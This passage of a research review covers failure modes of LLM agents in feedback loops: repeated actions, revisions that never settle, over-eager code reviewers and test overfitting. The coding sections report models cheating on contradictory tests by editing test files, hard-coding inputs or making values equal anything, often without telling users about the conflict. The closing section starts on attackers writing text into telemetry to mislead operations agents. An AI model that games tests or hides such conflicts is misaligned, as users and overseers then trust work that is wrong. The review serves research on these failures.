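The increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance, but Opus and Sonnet paid more on all ten demand sequences. False alarms caused 44% to 90% of each model's loss. Even when the port closed, none of the four models saved money on average.

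Over-ordering alone does not explain Sonnet's result. Joo and colleagues calculated that a fixed rule with equally large extra orders would have lost only 23 to 37. Sonnet's wholesaler also stocked up, which depleted the importer's stock just before the port closed. The importer then kept placing orders that could not arrive until the port reopened. After an update to 70% and a closure, the importer's backlog was three times as large as it would have been without the warnings. At the retailer and the factory, Sonnet even ordered more when more goods were already on their way.

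In normal weather, by contrast, the orders of all four models varied less than customer demand at every firm. These newer models don't always produce a bullwhip, at least when they know the distribution of demand and the prompt lists the goods on order. Amar's small models did amplify ordinary demand, largely by ordering nothing for a few rounds and then placing a large order. Their written reasons suggest that they tracked goods in transit, so supply-line neglect is not the only cause.

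Joo and colleagues recommend checking whether an agent orders less when more goods are on their way, and testing it on false alarms as well as real closures. They also suggest giving each agent a single figure equal to its stock plus goods on order minus backlog, but have not yet tested whether this would stop Sonnet from ordering the same goods again.

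## Agents that repeat failed actions, and revisions that do not settle

In the typhoon experiment, one model's importer kept placing orders that could not arrive in time. Agents in other tasks also repeat actions they have already seen fail, such as clicking a button that does not respond or rerunning a command that returned an error. Each repeat uses time and money, and some have lasting effects, such as a duplicate payment. Agents that revise text or code can also get stuck making changes that no longer improve the work.

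### Cycles, loops and the loop ratio

*TIDE* (2026) measures repetition in the record of a run. It treats the run as a path through states, such as the arrangement of the pieces in a puzzle, and uses three definitions:

- A cycle is a series of actions that returns to an earlier state without passing through any other state twice. A single action that changes nothing is also a cycle.
- A loop is a cycle that exactly repeats the cycle just before it.
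- The loop ratio is the number of actions in loops divided by the number of all actions.

Suppose an agent walks between two rooms in the order A-B-A-B-A. Its first two actions form a cycle. The last two repeat that cycle and form a loop, so the loop ratio is two out of four actions, or 50%. The first cycle doesn't count as a loop because the agent may have learned something from it, even if it found nothing in room B.

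In longer alternations, the cycles A-B-A and B-A-B overlap, so the formula taken literally counts some actions twice. The paper's pseudocode, as written, counts only repeated actions that leave the state unchanged, and it gives the example above a ratio of zero. If the published figures come from that code, they understate looping.

### Which models loop

The experiments covered 17 models and five tasks: BlocksWorld (stacking blocks), FrozenLake (crossing a grid without falling into a hole), Sudoku, ALFWorld and WebShop. The table gives the loop ratios of eight models as percentages.

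| Model | FrozenLake | Sudoku | BlocksWorld | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63.3 | 15.7 | 51.0 | 17.5 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.0 | 22.5 | 15.8 | 36.7 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.7 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Phi-4 | 24.3 | 21.0 | 12.3 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.4 | 1.0 | 5.2 | 35.7 | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
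| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In *TIDE*, the ratio exceeded 10% in 18 of the 85 combinations of model and task, mostly with small models, and it never exceeded 1% for the four models from DeepSeek and Google. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that many advanced models often fall into loops. Larger models did not always loop less. Qwen3-30B-A3B looped far less than Qwen3-4B on WebShop but slightly more on FrozenLake.

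Models that reason well but use feedback poorly are better evidence for the paper's concern. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved 97% to 100% of the three kinds of puzzle with almost no loops. On ALFWorld, where an agent must search a house for objects it can't see at first, it completed 50.7% of tasks and spent 9.5% of its actions in loops. Phi-4-reasoning looped less than the ordinary Phi-4 on all three puzzles but far more on WebShop.

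An agent can have a low loop ratio and still fail, because it can wander, fall into a hole or give up without repeating itself. Llama-3.1-8B spent 5.4% of its FrozenLake actions in loops but solved only 12% of the grids. The four models the paper examined did worse on the FrozenLake tasks where they looped more, but task difficulty could cause both.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking can loop heavily even with a capable model. The ratio was 36.8% on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, when GPT-4o planned the steps and a smaller model, ScaleCUA-7B, carried them out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio was 1.4% on OSWorld but 21.6% on WindowsAgentArena, where it completed no tasks. Clicks made up about half of the looped actions for four of the five systems tested on OSWorld, and the paper suggests that the agents kept missing what they meant to click. These figures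 are less certain than the puzzle results because a program judged whether two screenshots showed the same state, and it could have missed small changes.

### When a longer history hurts

An agent needs a record of its past actions to notice that it is repeating them. But a prompt that repeats one action many times can make a model more likely to choose it again, as happened with the smallest Gemma2 model in the bandit tasks. *TIDE* compared agents that saw their whole history with agents that saw only the task and the current state. Its score is the share of tasks solved by each step, averaged over all steps up to a limit, so it rises when an agent solves more tasks or solves them sooner.

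On ALFWorld and WebShop, history helped all 17 models, and without it none scored above 3 out of 100. In the puzzles, where the agent sees the whole board at every step, history lowered the score in 11 of 51 combinations. Most of these losses were small, but Phi-4-reasoning's score on FrozenLake fell the most, from 70.7 without history to 48.8 with it. When the researchers varied how many recent turns an agent could see, most of the benefit came from the last five. A developer could often shorten the history without losing much, though an agent that sees only five turns can't notice a ten-turn cycle.

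### Choices become predictable before a loop begins

In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues studied agents that work by typing commands. Once these agents enter a loop, they rarely recover and usually continue until they run out of time or reach their output limit. Their choices become more predictable tens to hundreds of turns before the first repetition.

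Duan and colleagues measure this with entropy. If a model gives its possible next choices the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Two equally likely choices have an entropy of 1 bit. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, the entropy is 0.08 bits. The calculation uses the probabilities of the tokens in each action, so it only works with models whose token probabilities are available.

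The warning signal uses the Mann–Whitney U test to compare the entropy of an agent's most recent actions with a baseline from runs without loops. The test pairs every recent value with every baseline value and counts how often the recent one is lower. If the recent values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and the baseline values are 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, the recent value is lower in 11 of the 12 pairs, compared with about half if nothing had changed. The signal is easy to compute during a run, but it needs calibration. An agent doing routine work correctly is also predictable, and repeating the test at every turn creates many chances for a false alarm.

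*TIDE* likewise found lower entropy in looped actions than in others and attributes the loops to overconfidence. The loops could also cause the low entropy, since each repetition adds another copy of the action to the prompt and makes the next copy more likely. But Duan and colleagues found that entropy falls before any repetition, which suggests that this effect is not the whole explanation.

### Raising the temperature or summarising the history

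Duan and colleagues tried two remedies. One raises the temperature, and the other replaces the history with a summary, which removes the repeated actions from the prompt.

| Model | Loop rate, no remedy | Higher temperature | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Changing the temperature reduced looping more than summaries did with both models, but most of the looping remained. Duan and colleagues still prefer summaries for strong models because they preserve the agent's accuracy better.

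Raising the temperature can break a loop, but it can also damage the agent's work. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of repeating a failed action and a 1% chance of trying another. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the chance of trying another action to 9%, so the probability of escaping within ten turns rises from 10% to 62%. But temperature affects every token. If a correct command has 30 tokens, each with a 99% chance of being right and one wrong alternative, the agent types it correctly 74% of the time at temperature 1 and only 6% of the time at temperature 2. Raising the temperature only after a warning limits this damage.

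Summaries can also fail, because an agent may repeat a failed attempt that its summary omits. *TIDE* had four small models summarise their own runs on five tasks, and scores fell in 19 of the 20 model-task combinations. On ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 38.3 to 25.5 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 12.8 to 4.4. These agents used summaries in every run, not just when a loop seemed likely, so the results don't contradict Duan and colleagues. Still, it seems worth testing whether a model can write useful summaries before relying on this remedy.

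### Revisions that settle and revisions that wander

When a model repeatedly revises a text, there may be no failed action to notice. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) describes three ways this can develop. In a contractive loop, the versions settle close together in meaning. In an oscillatory loop, they alternate among a few distinct meanings. In an exploratory loop, they keep changing without settling or returning.

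To tell these apart, Tacheny converts each version into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near one another. Versions belong to the same cluster if each is similar enough to the one before and the whole group stays compact, with a few exceptions allowed. The versions formed stable clusters when a model repeatedly paraphrased its own output, but none when it repeatedly negated its output. No sustained oscillation appeared in the experiments, although repeated negation might be expected to alternate between a sentence and its opposite.

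Tacheny concludes that the prompt, not the model, controls which pattern appears. The comparison shows that the prompt matters, but it can't rule out an effect of the model, because both loops used the same one.

GPT-5.5's revisions of research abstracts were strongly contractive. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, the model revised 50 abstracts ten times each. The researchers measured each change by edit distance, the number of single characters inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the longer version. At the default temperature, the average edit distance in round t was close to

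0.0585·e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

The first term shrinks by about 60% per round. The second is a floor of 0.7%, which represents small changes in wording and punctuation that continue after the text has settled.

| | Default temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts that reached a round with no change | 94% | 100% |
| Average number of revisions before that round | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Abstracts unchanged in the last round | 56% | 92% |

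At temperature 0, all 50 abstracts reached a round with no change, yet four changed again in the last round. A deterministic model would never alter a text it had already returned unchanged, so some randomness remained even at temperature 0.

The researchers propose stopping once the edit distance is below 2% and the word count changes by less than 3% for two revisions in a row. By this test, every abstract settled, after an average of 2.4 revisions at the default temperature and 1.4 at temperature 0. The prompt probably helped, because it included an instruction for GPT-5.5 to leave a sentence alone if it was already as good as possible.

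Some evidence suggests that the settled abstracts were better. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared three versions of each of ten abstracts and rated the tenth revision best every time. That revision averaged 5 out of 5 for clarity, conciseness and style, compared with 4.0, 3.9 and 3.5 for the originals. But one language model may be biased towards another's style, and no human expert checked the sample.

### Reviewers that always find another fault

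A prompt that asks for faults can lead a model to change work that has none. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Mahon (2026) had several models repeatedly look for bugs and fix them in both correct and faulty programs. The models consistently reported bugs in correct programs, and they damaged correct programs at a higher rate than they repaired faulty ones. In many runs, the model ended up adding and removing the same changes indefinitely, an oscillation that Tacheny did not observe.

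Simple arithmetic shows what these rates imply for a collection of programs. Let c be the share that is correct, r the share of faulty programs that each round repairs, and d the share of correct programs that it damages. After one more round, the correct share is

(1 − d)·c + r·(1 − c)

If the rates stay constant, the correct share approaches r / (r + d), wherever it starts. This limit is below 50% when d is larger than r. With invented rates of r = 10% and d = 15%, the limit is 40%, and a collection that starts 90% correct falls to 77.5% after one round and 52% after five. Another round helps only if fewer than 40% of the programs are currently correct, so blind repair makes sense only for code that is probably broken. Real rates will vary from program to program, so this example illustrates the direction of the change, not its speed.

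Mahon also found a direction in the models' internal activity that controls how readily they edit programs. Shifting the activity along this direction is close to adjusting the strength of correction, though reducing that strength would presumably also make a model miss more real bugs.

The results are less bleak when edits are checked against tests. Imbue (2026) used three agents on tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real programming problems. One agent wrote the code, a second reviewed it and a third fixed what the reviewer had found. In more than 70% of trials, the review did not change the score. Some of the fixes were real improvements that the benchmark's tests could not detect. In one case, a program repeated its setup every time it looked up its version number, because it never recorded that the setup was complete. The reviewer noticed this, and the fixer added the missing line.

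Automatic review is common enough for these faults to matter. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. Of the respondents, 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code those agents had written, and only 14% said they had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.

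Such reviews can also go on for a long time. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), one change proposed by Anthropic's Claude Code team went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. The team also described a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. If a reviewer may criticise the whole program, it can keep finding faults long after the change is sound. Limiting it to the changed lines would reduce the number of faults it reports, but it could then miss problems that the change causes elsewhere.

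### A stopping rule that checks change and quality

Most loops between a writer and a critic simply stop after a fixed number of rounds. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tested a rule that looks at the drafts instead. The loop stops as soon as one of four conditions holds:

1. The critic approves the draft.
2. The draft's meaning has hardly changed for two rounds in a row. The rule measures this by the distance between embeddings, which must stay below 0.06.
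3. A judging model's quality score has not risen since the previous round.
4. The loop has reached six rounds.

One question in the data is whether cypress and ajuga are both genera. The first draft had 16 words and the fourth had 162. The distances between successive drafts were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the second condition alone would stop the loop after the fourth draft. The quality score rose from 0.54 to 0.64 by the third draft and then fell to 0.62.

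Shrivastava generated six drafts for each question and applied every rule to the same drafts, so differences between rules did not come from differences in the drafts. The table gives the results for 60 test questions. The token counts include the judge's tokens only for rules that used the judge to decide when to stop. The baseline quality score was 0.670.

| Rule | Average rounds | Tokens used | Change in quality score |
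|---|---|---|---|
| Always six rounds | 6.0 | baseline | baseline |
| Critic's approval, or six rounds | 6.0 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Little change in meaning, or six rounds | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Always three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| First draft only | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| All four conditions | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Best-scoring round, chosen with hindsight | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

Waiting for the critic's approval saved nothing. The full rule stopped soonest of the adaptive rules, but it called the judge in every round, which more than doubled the cost without improving quality. Checking only for change between drafts saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss in quality. A fixed limit of three rounds saved more, so these results don't show that a stopping rule based on the drafts is better than a lower round limit.

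Keeping the first draft scored highest of any practical rule, although its lead could be due to chance. The questions had short answers that a model could often find in one attempt, so revision had little to add. The writer, critic and judge were also the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B. A long report might benefit from more rounds of revision.

Shrivastava treats the gap of 0.115 between the best-scoring round and the final draft as the main opportunity for improvement. Some of that gap is probably luck, because the same judge's scores both selected the best round and measured its quality. If all six drafts were equally good and the judge's scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.09, the highest score would still average about 0.11 above the final draft's. Rescoring both drafts with a second judge that had no part in the selection could show how much of the gap is real.

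### Why a settled answer can still be wrong

Each check for change compares a draft only with the previous draft, so it can miss an error that both contain. If a writer misreads a date in the first round and neither it nor the critic looks at the source again, every later draft can repeat the error, and the distance between drafts can fall to zero. An important change can also produce a small distance. Inserting "not" and a space into an abstract of 1,000 characters gives an edit distance of 0.4%, below the 2% limit, even if it reverses the main finding.

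An earlier version of Shrivastava's project claimed a mathematical guarantee that the drafts would converge. It relied on Banach's fixed-point theorem, which concerns a process f that brings any two starting points closer together by at least a constant factor:

distance(f(x), f(y)) ≤ L · distance(x, y), with L below 1

Repeating such a process leads to the same end point from any start. For example, repeatedly halving a number and adding 1 always leads towards 2. Shrivastava dropped the claim because nobody has proved that a language model's revisions satisfy this condition, and because the same prompt can produce different drafts. In the test data, the distance between drafts fell on average, but fell at every step for only about 5% of questions.

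Even if the theorem had applied, it would not have guaranteed a correct answer, because a process that always ends at the same wrong answer also satisfies it. Ending at the same point from every draft would also be a fault if different questions needed different answers.

Shrivastava does prove that the loop ends, because it stops after at most six rounds, whatever the other checks find. That limit matters for cycles like those Mahon observed. If a model alternates between two versions of a program, each version differs from the last, so a check that only compares successive versions may never stop the loop. Comparing each version with all the earlier ones would detect the cycle the first time the model returned to an earlier version, provided it restored the code exactly.

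A limit on rounds ends a loop whether or not the problem is solved. In an experiment by the security company Contrast Security, agents built a secure way for users to change their email address. The reviewing agents saw the same problem but disagreed about how to fix it. After three rounds and about half an hour, the main security flaw remained, the list of findings had grown, and the loop stopped only because it had used up its rounds. This was a single run, but it shows why a program should record which condition ended a loop, as Shrivastava's does. If the loop ran out of rounds, a developer can then send the work to a person instead of treating it as approved.

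## Coding agents guided by incomplete tests

A coding agent can run tests, as in the repair of auth.ts, to get outside evidence of whether its work is right, which it can't get by comparing successive drafts. Many agents stop once every test passes. But tests cover only some of the inputs a program can receive, so a program that passes them all may still be wrong on others. An agent can also make a failing test pass by changing the test.

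### A wrong program that passes every visible test

Suppose a function decides whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. The programmer forgot the part about 400, so the function gives the wrong answer for 2000, and a user reports the error. The agent fixes this by deleting the exception for years divisible by 100.

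| Year tested | Leap year? | Original program | Patched program | Can the agent see this test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | No | No | No | Yes |
| 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2000 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1900 | No | No | Yes | No |

The patch passes all three visible tests but fails the hidden one, which the original program passed. A correct patch would also pass the visible tests, so the agent gets the same feedback for this patch as for a correct one. Because the reported error is zero, the agent would change nothing even with a stronger correction or another round.

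### Patches for 449 real problems

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, measured how often this happens on 449 problems that users had reported in Python projects. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o through the same procedure:

1. The model writes a patch from the problem report, using a repair program called Agentless.
2. The same model writes a test from the same report, using a program called e-Otter++.
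3. If the test fails on the original code and passes on the patched code, the loop stops. Otherwise the model reads the results, changes the program or the test, and tries again, up to 15 times.
4. The researchers run the withheld tests, which the projects' developers wrote, to judge the patch.

The table counts only patches that passed their generated tests. Refinement is the third step.

| Model and stage | Passed generated tests | Also passed withheld tests | Failed withheld tests | Failure rate |
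|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before refinement | 229 | 179 | 50 | 21.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after refinement | 251 | 187 | 64 | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o, before refinement | 176 | 118 | 58 | 33.0% |
| GPT-4o, after refinement | 198 | 127 | 71 | 35.9% |

Refinement raised the failure rate for both models, but it also raised the number of patches that passed both sets of tests, from 179 to 187 with Claude and from 118 to 127 with GPT-4o. It added 22 patches per model to the group that passed the generated tests, and these were much less reliable than the earlier ones. Of the 22, 14 failed the withheld tests with Claude (64%) and 13 with GPT-4o (59%). The model had revised these patches until they passed the generated tests, which had played no part in writing the earlier patches.

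The real gain was also smaller than it looked. With Claude, the net gain was five tasks out of 449. Eight of the 22 new patches were right, but one of those had already been right before refinement, and two other patches went from right to wrong.

One of the problems came from Django, a system for building websites. Its administration pages displayed stored data as {'foo': 'bar'} instead of {"foo": "bar"}, the correct form in the JSON data format. The generated test checked only this example, and the refined patch passed by converting the data to JSON. If the conversion failed, the patch displayed a blank placeholder. It therefore failed a withheld test that included data JSON can't represent and expected the page to show that data in its original form.

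Hiding the generated test from the model did not solve the problem. When the only feedback was that the test had not yet passed, 8 of Claude's 14 new patches and 11 of GPT-4o's 16 still failed the withheld tests. Returning only a score limited overfitting in Bertran and colleagues' experiments, but those used thousands of validation cases. Here, a single test covered a small part of one coding problem, whether or not the model could see it.

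Better tests helped only modestly. When Ahmed and colleagues ran the loop with the developers' tests for the fix, Claude solved 14 more tasks. But of the patches that passed those tests, 5.8% of Claude's and 11.3% of GPT-4o's broke something else in the program.

### Withheld tests can also be wrong

The failure rates measure disagreement between two sets of tests, and the withheld set is sometimes wrong. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) audited 33 studies and found evidence that such tests sometimes accept incorrect patches and sometimes reject correct ones.

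Some withheld tests are too weak to catch wrong patches. PatchDiff, one of the audited studies, examined 877 patches that had passed a benchmark's tests. The developers' full set of tests showed that 68 were wrong. On new inputs, 260 of the patched programs behaved differently from the developers' versions. People inspected 77 of those 260 and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but could not decide about the other 51.

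Other tests are too strict because they require details of the developers' solution that the problem report doesn't include. A project to strengthen the tests for 500 tasks initially added such tests to 53 of them. Filtering patches with imperfect tests can therefore discard correct ones. In another audited study, 47.8% of the patches that passed a set of generated tests were correct, but the tests rejected four-fifths of the correct patches.

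Wu and colleagues recommend reporting which tests influenced a patch and which the researchers ran only after choosing it. A test that has guided revisions is no longer held out, though it can still show when later changes break the code.

### Repairing a test until it checks almost nothing

In Ahmed and colleagues' loop, the model could change the test as well as the program. With Claude, 22 patches that had failed passed after refinement. Claude had changed only the program for 18 of them, only the test for three, and both for one. Changing a generated test is reasonable if the test is wrong, but a loop that rewards passing gives the model no reason to keep the test strict.

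Li, Yu and Yuan (2026), in *Escaping the Self-Repair Trap*, studied how tests weaken under this pressure. They took 500 tests from 38 Java projects and removed the assertion, the line that states what the result should be. A model then had to write a new one. In one case, the test added a connection to a pool, and the right assertion was that the pool now held one connection. ChatAssert, an earlier system that repairs failed assertions, went through three versions:

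1. The pool named "default" holds exactly one connection. This failed because the pool had another name.
2. The pool named "default" holds at least one connection. This failed for the same reason.
3. The connection manager exists. This passed, but it would also pass if adding a connection did nothing.

The researchers measured an assertion's strength with a program that inserts small faults into the code and counts how many the test catches. The table gives this number as a percentage of what the developers' own assertions caught, using only tasks on which every method produced a passing assertion.

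| Method | Qwen3-Coder-30B: assertions that passed | Faults caught | GPT-5-mini: assertions that passed | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 55.0% | 92.8% | 61.4% | 91.7% |
| ChatAssert, with repair | 68.4% | 87.5% | 73.2% | 86.3% |
| DCAware, without repair | 80.8% | 93.7% | 88.2% | 92.8% |
| Assertion that is always true | – | 39.8% | – | 41.9% |

An assertion that is always true still catches about 40% of the faults, because those faults crash the program before it reaches the assertion. Among tests that passed, ChatAssert's assertions caught about a tenth fewer of the remaining faults than assertions written in a single attempt. The two methods differ in more than the repair step, so repair may not explain the whole difference. But over the full set of tasks, ChatAssert caught more faults than the single attempt (with Qwen, 59.0% against 50.8%), because more of its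 assertions ran successfully.

DCAware, the researchers' own method, avoids repair by giving the model better information at the start. The model receives an outline of the relevant code, uses a debugger to get the values it needs, and writes the assertion once. With GPT-5-mini, this cost $0.87 for all 500 tasks, compared with $3.13 for ChatAssert. But the method relies on the current program being correct. If the program has a bug, the debugger returns the wrong value, and the new test may require that value.

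### Tests that appear to improve

Feedback can also reward a test for reporting faults that don't exist. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) had two small models write tests for programming-competition problems. The models often got the expected output wrong. On one set of 114 problems, it matched the output of three accepted solutions only 28% of the time for one model and 50% for the other.

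A common shortcut is to run one accepted solution and treat its output as correct. This fails if the input breaks the rules of the problem. Suppose the input must be a list with at least one number, but a test uses an empty list. If the accepted solution prints 0 and another program crashes, the test appears to reveal a bug, although neither program had to handle that input.

On the same 114 problems, the share of faulty programs caught seemed to rise by 11.6 and 12.6 percentage points when the researchers added six altered versions of the models' inputs. After they removed tests on which other accepted solutions failed or disagreed, the gains were only 2.1 and 2.2 points. Across all the problem sets where they compared the two methods, asking the models for new tests worked 6 to 19 points better than altering old ones, with the same number of candidates.

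Liang and colleagues also tested whether the content of the feedback mattered. Over three rounds, they told a model which faulty programs each of its inputs had caught. A placebo version shuffled this information, so the model received the same amount of feedback but the wrong inputs were credited. Real feedback beat the placebo by 0.13 points with one model and lost to it by 0.50 with the other, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. On a second set of problems, real feedback had a small advantage with one model, but this disappeared when the researchers compared equal numbers of usable tests. The feedback identified programs only by code numbers and never showed their text or output, so richer feedback might have helped more. Still, improvement over several rounds is weak evidence that an agent learned from its results unless the experiment includes a comparison like this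 one.

### When passing requires breaking the specification

In an ordinary task, it can be hard to tell whether an agent misunderstood the problem or exploited the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes this ambiguity by changing tests so that they contradict the written specification. For example, if a function should return 4, a changed test might require 5. An agent can pass only by violating the specification, so its pass rate measures how often it cheats.

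They applied this to 103 short programming problems and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. GPT-5 was told to stop and explain any flawed test, but it cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered test value. It cheated on only 2.9% of the short problems with the same kind of change. Some agents edited the test file, which their instructions forbade. Others wrote code that recognised the test's input, returned a different answer on the second call, or made a value count as equal to anything.

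Letting agents submit several times, with feedback between attempts, raised average success on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the cheating rate on tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%.

Newer models vary even more. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. Each model made 120 attempts.

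| Model | Attempts that cheated | Of these, edited the test file | Of these, clearly explained the conflict to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 (65%) | 9 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 (69%) | 18 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 (69%) | 0 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 (86%) | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 (100%) | 0 | 0 |

The model cheated mostly by changing the program to suit the bad test, leaving the test file alone. Neither a rule against editing tests nor a check that they are unchanged would have stopped this. In 97% of the attempts where it cheated, the model recognised the conflict in its reasoning, so it rarely cheated because of a misunderstanding.

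It is debatable whether every such attempt counts as cheating, because the instructions told the agent to follow the specification but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed, without stating which took priority. When Ozer and Nti added guidance to put the specification first, leave a conflicting test failing and report it, none of the seven models cheated in 280 further attempts. The agents' reports are a stronger reason for criticism, since most of those from GPT-5.6 Sol and all of those from Gemini did not clearly explain the conflict to the user.

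Clear instructions may reduce cheating less on larger tasks. In the ImpossibleBench experiments, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on short problems with contradictory tests, but only from 66% to 54% on SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests. Letting the agent end the task and request human help reduced the SWE-bench rate to 9%, though this option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

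Some of the latest models exploit tests less often. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports the share of each model's passed tasks on SWE-Bench Pro that involved a confirmed violation, where an honest solution is possible. This share fell from 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for GPT-6 Astra, and from 73% for Claude Fable 5 to 11% for Fable 5.1. Differences in which tasks the models passed explained only about seven percentage points of the drop for Fable. The improvement may not extend to other work. *CheatBench* (2026), which covers ten categories of task including mathematics and office work, found that cheating was still common among leading models.

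### Finding contradictions before the agent starts

A developer can also look for bad tests before an agent sees them. In *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026), one model turns the task description into a formal specification without seeing the tests, and a separate run translates the tests. A proof-checking program then determines whether the two conflict. With GPT-5.6 Sol, this method wrongly cleared 8.1% of SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, compared with 39.8% when the model judged the tests directly. It also reached no conclusion on 34.9% and raised false alarms on 6.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 2.3% for direct judgment.

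The proof applies to the translations, so its reliability depends on their accuracy. In a manual check of 60 proofs, 52 rested on faithful translations. The method also detects only contradictions, so it would not flag the three visible leap-year tests, which agree with the rule but let a wrong program pass.

### A separate agent writes the test

When one agent writes both the patch and the test, it can make the same mistake in each. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ExecCritic*, give the two jobs to separate agents:

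1. A Test agent reads the problem report and the original code, and writes a test without seeing any patch.
2. A control program checks that the test runs and fails on the original code. The Test agent has five attempts to meet this condition.
3. The control program fixes the test in place. A Repair agent writes a patch, reads the test result and can revise the patch up to five times, but it can't change the test.
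4. The loop ends when the patch passes. The Repair agent may also submit a patch that fails if it believes the test is wrong.

Both agents used Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B. The researchers trained each one for its job and measured the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 SWE-bench tasks.

| Repair agent | Source of the test | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | No test | 61.2% |
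| Untrained | Untrained Test agent | 57.3% |
| Untrained | GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% |
| Trained | No test | 68.3% |
| Trained | Trained Test agent | 72.6% |

The untrained Repair agent did worse when it was given separate, fixed tests of poor quality. Only 22.2% of the untrained Test agent's tests both failed on the original code and passed on the developers' fix, so the Repair agent often had a wrong or useless target. Training raised this share to 62.2%. During training, the system ran each test on patches already known to be right or wrong, and gave the full reward only if the test classified all of them correctly.

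The complete system's solve rate was 11.4 percentage points higher than that of the untrained Repair agent alone. Training the Repair agent added 7.1 points, and the trained Test agent's tests added the other 4.3. The complete system also used more computation. The Repair agent could not edit the same tests in any of these comparisons, so they show the value of good tests more clearly than the value of preventing the agent from editing them.

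Tao and colleagues caution that their agents are independent only in what they see and what they may edit. Both start from the same report and can misread it in the same way. In the leap-year example, a Test agent that reads only about the year 2000 could write a test for that year alone. The control program would accept the test because it fails on the original program. The wrong patch would then pass, and the loop would end at once. The Repair agent may submit a patch that fails the test, which helps when the test is too strict but not when it checks too little.

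## An operations agent misled by false telemetry

Weak tests can mislead a coding agent without anyone intending it. An operations agent, which diagnoses and repairs faults in running software, also depends on feedback that a stranger can write in order to deceive it. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, tested how well such deception works. They released the study in 2025 and published the final version at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. (AIOps is short for AI for IT operations.)

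### What telemetry contains and who can write it

Telemetry is the data that a running system records about itself. It has three main forms:

- Logs are text records of single events, such as a failed login.
- Metrics are measurements over time, such as the number of requests per second.
- Traces follow one request through the parts of a system and show where it slowed down or failed.

An alert, a support ticket or a schedule starts the agent. It queries the telemetry, usually over several rounds, until it settles on a cause. It then submits a diagnosis and remedy to an engineer, or to another agent that applies the remedy. In *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark for operations agents, the agent has 19 tools for reading alerts, telemetry and source code, reporting incidents and making controlled changes to the live system.

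The system's own software writes the telemetry, but some of the text it records comes from outside. When a visitor tries to log in with a username that doesn't exist, for example, the server may log that name because engineers might need it to investigate. The visitor has then written part of the log. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) points out that cloud providers also record, word for word, the file names and browser descriptions that clients send. Anyone who can send a request to a service can therefore add text to the telemetry that its maintenance agent reads.

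### The attack and how often it worked

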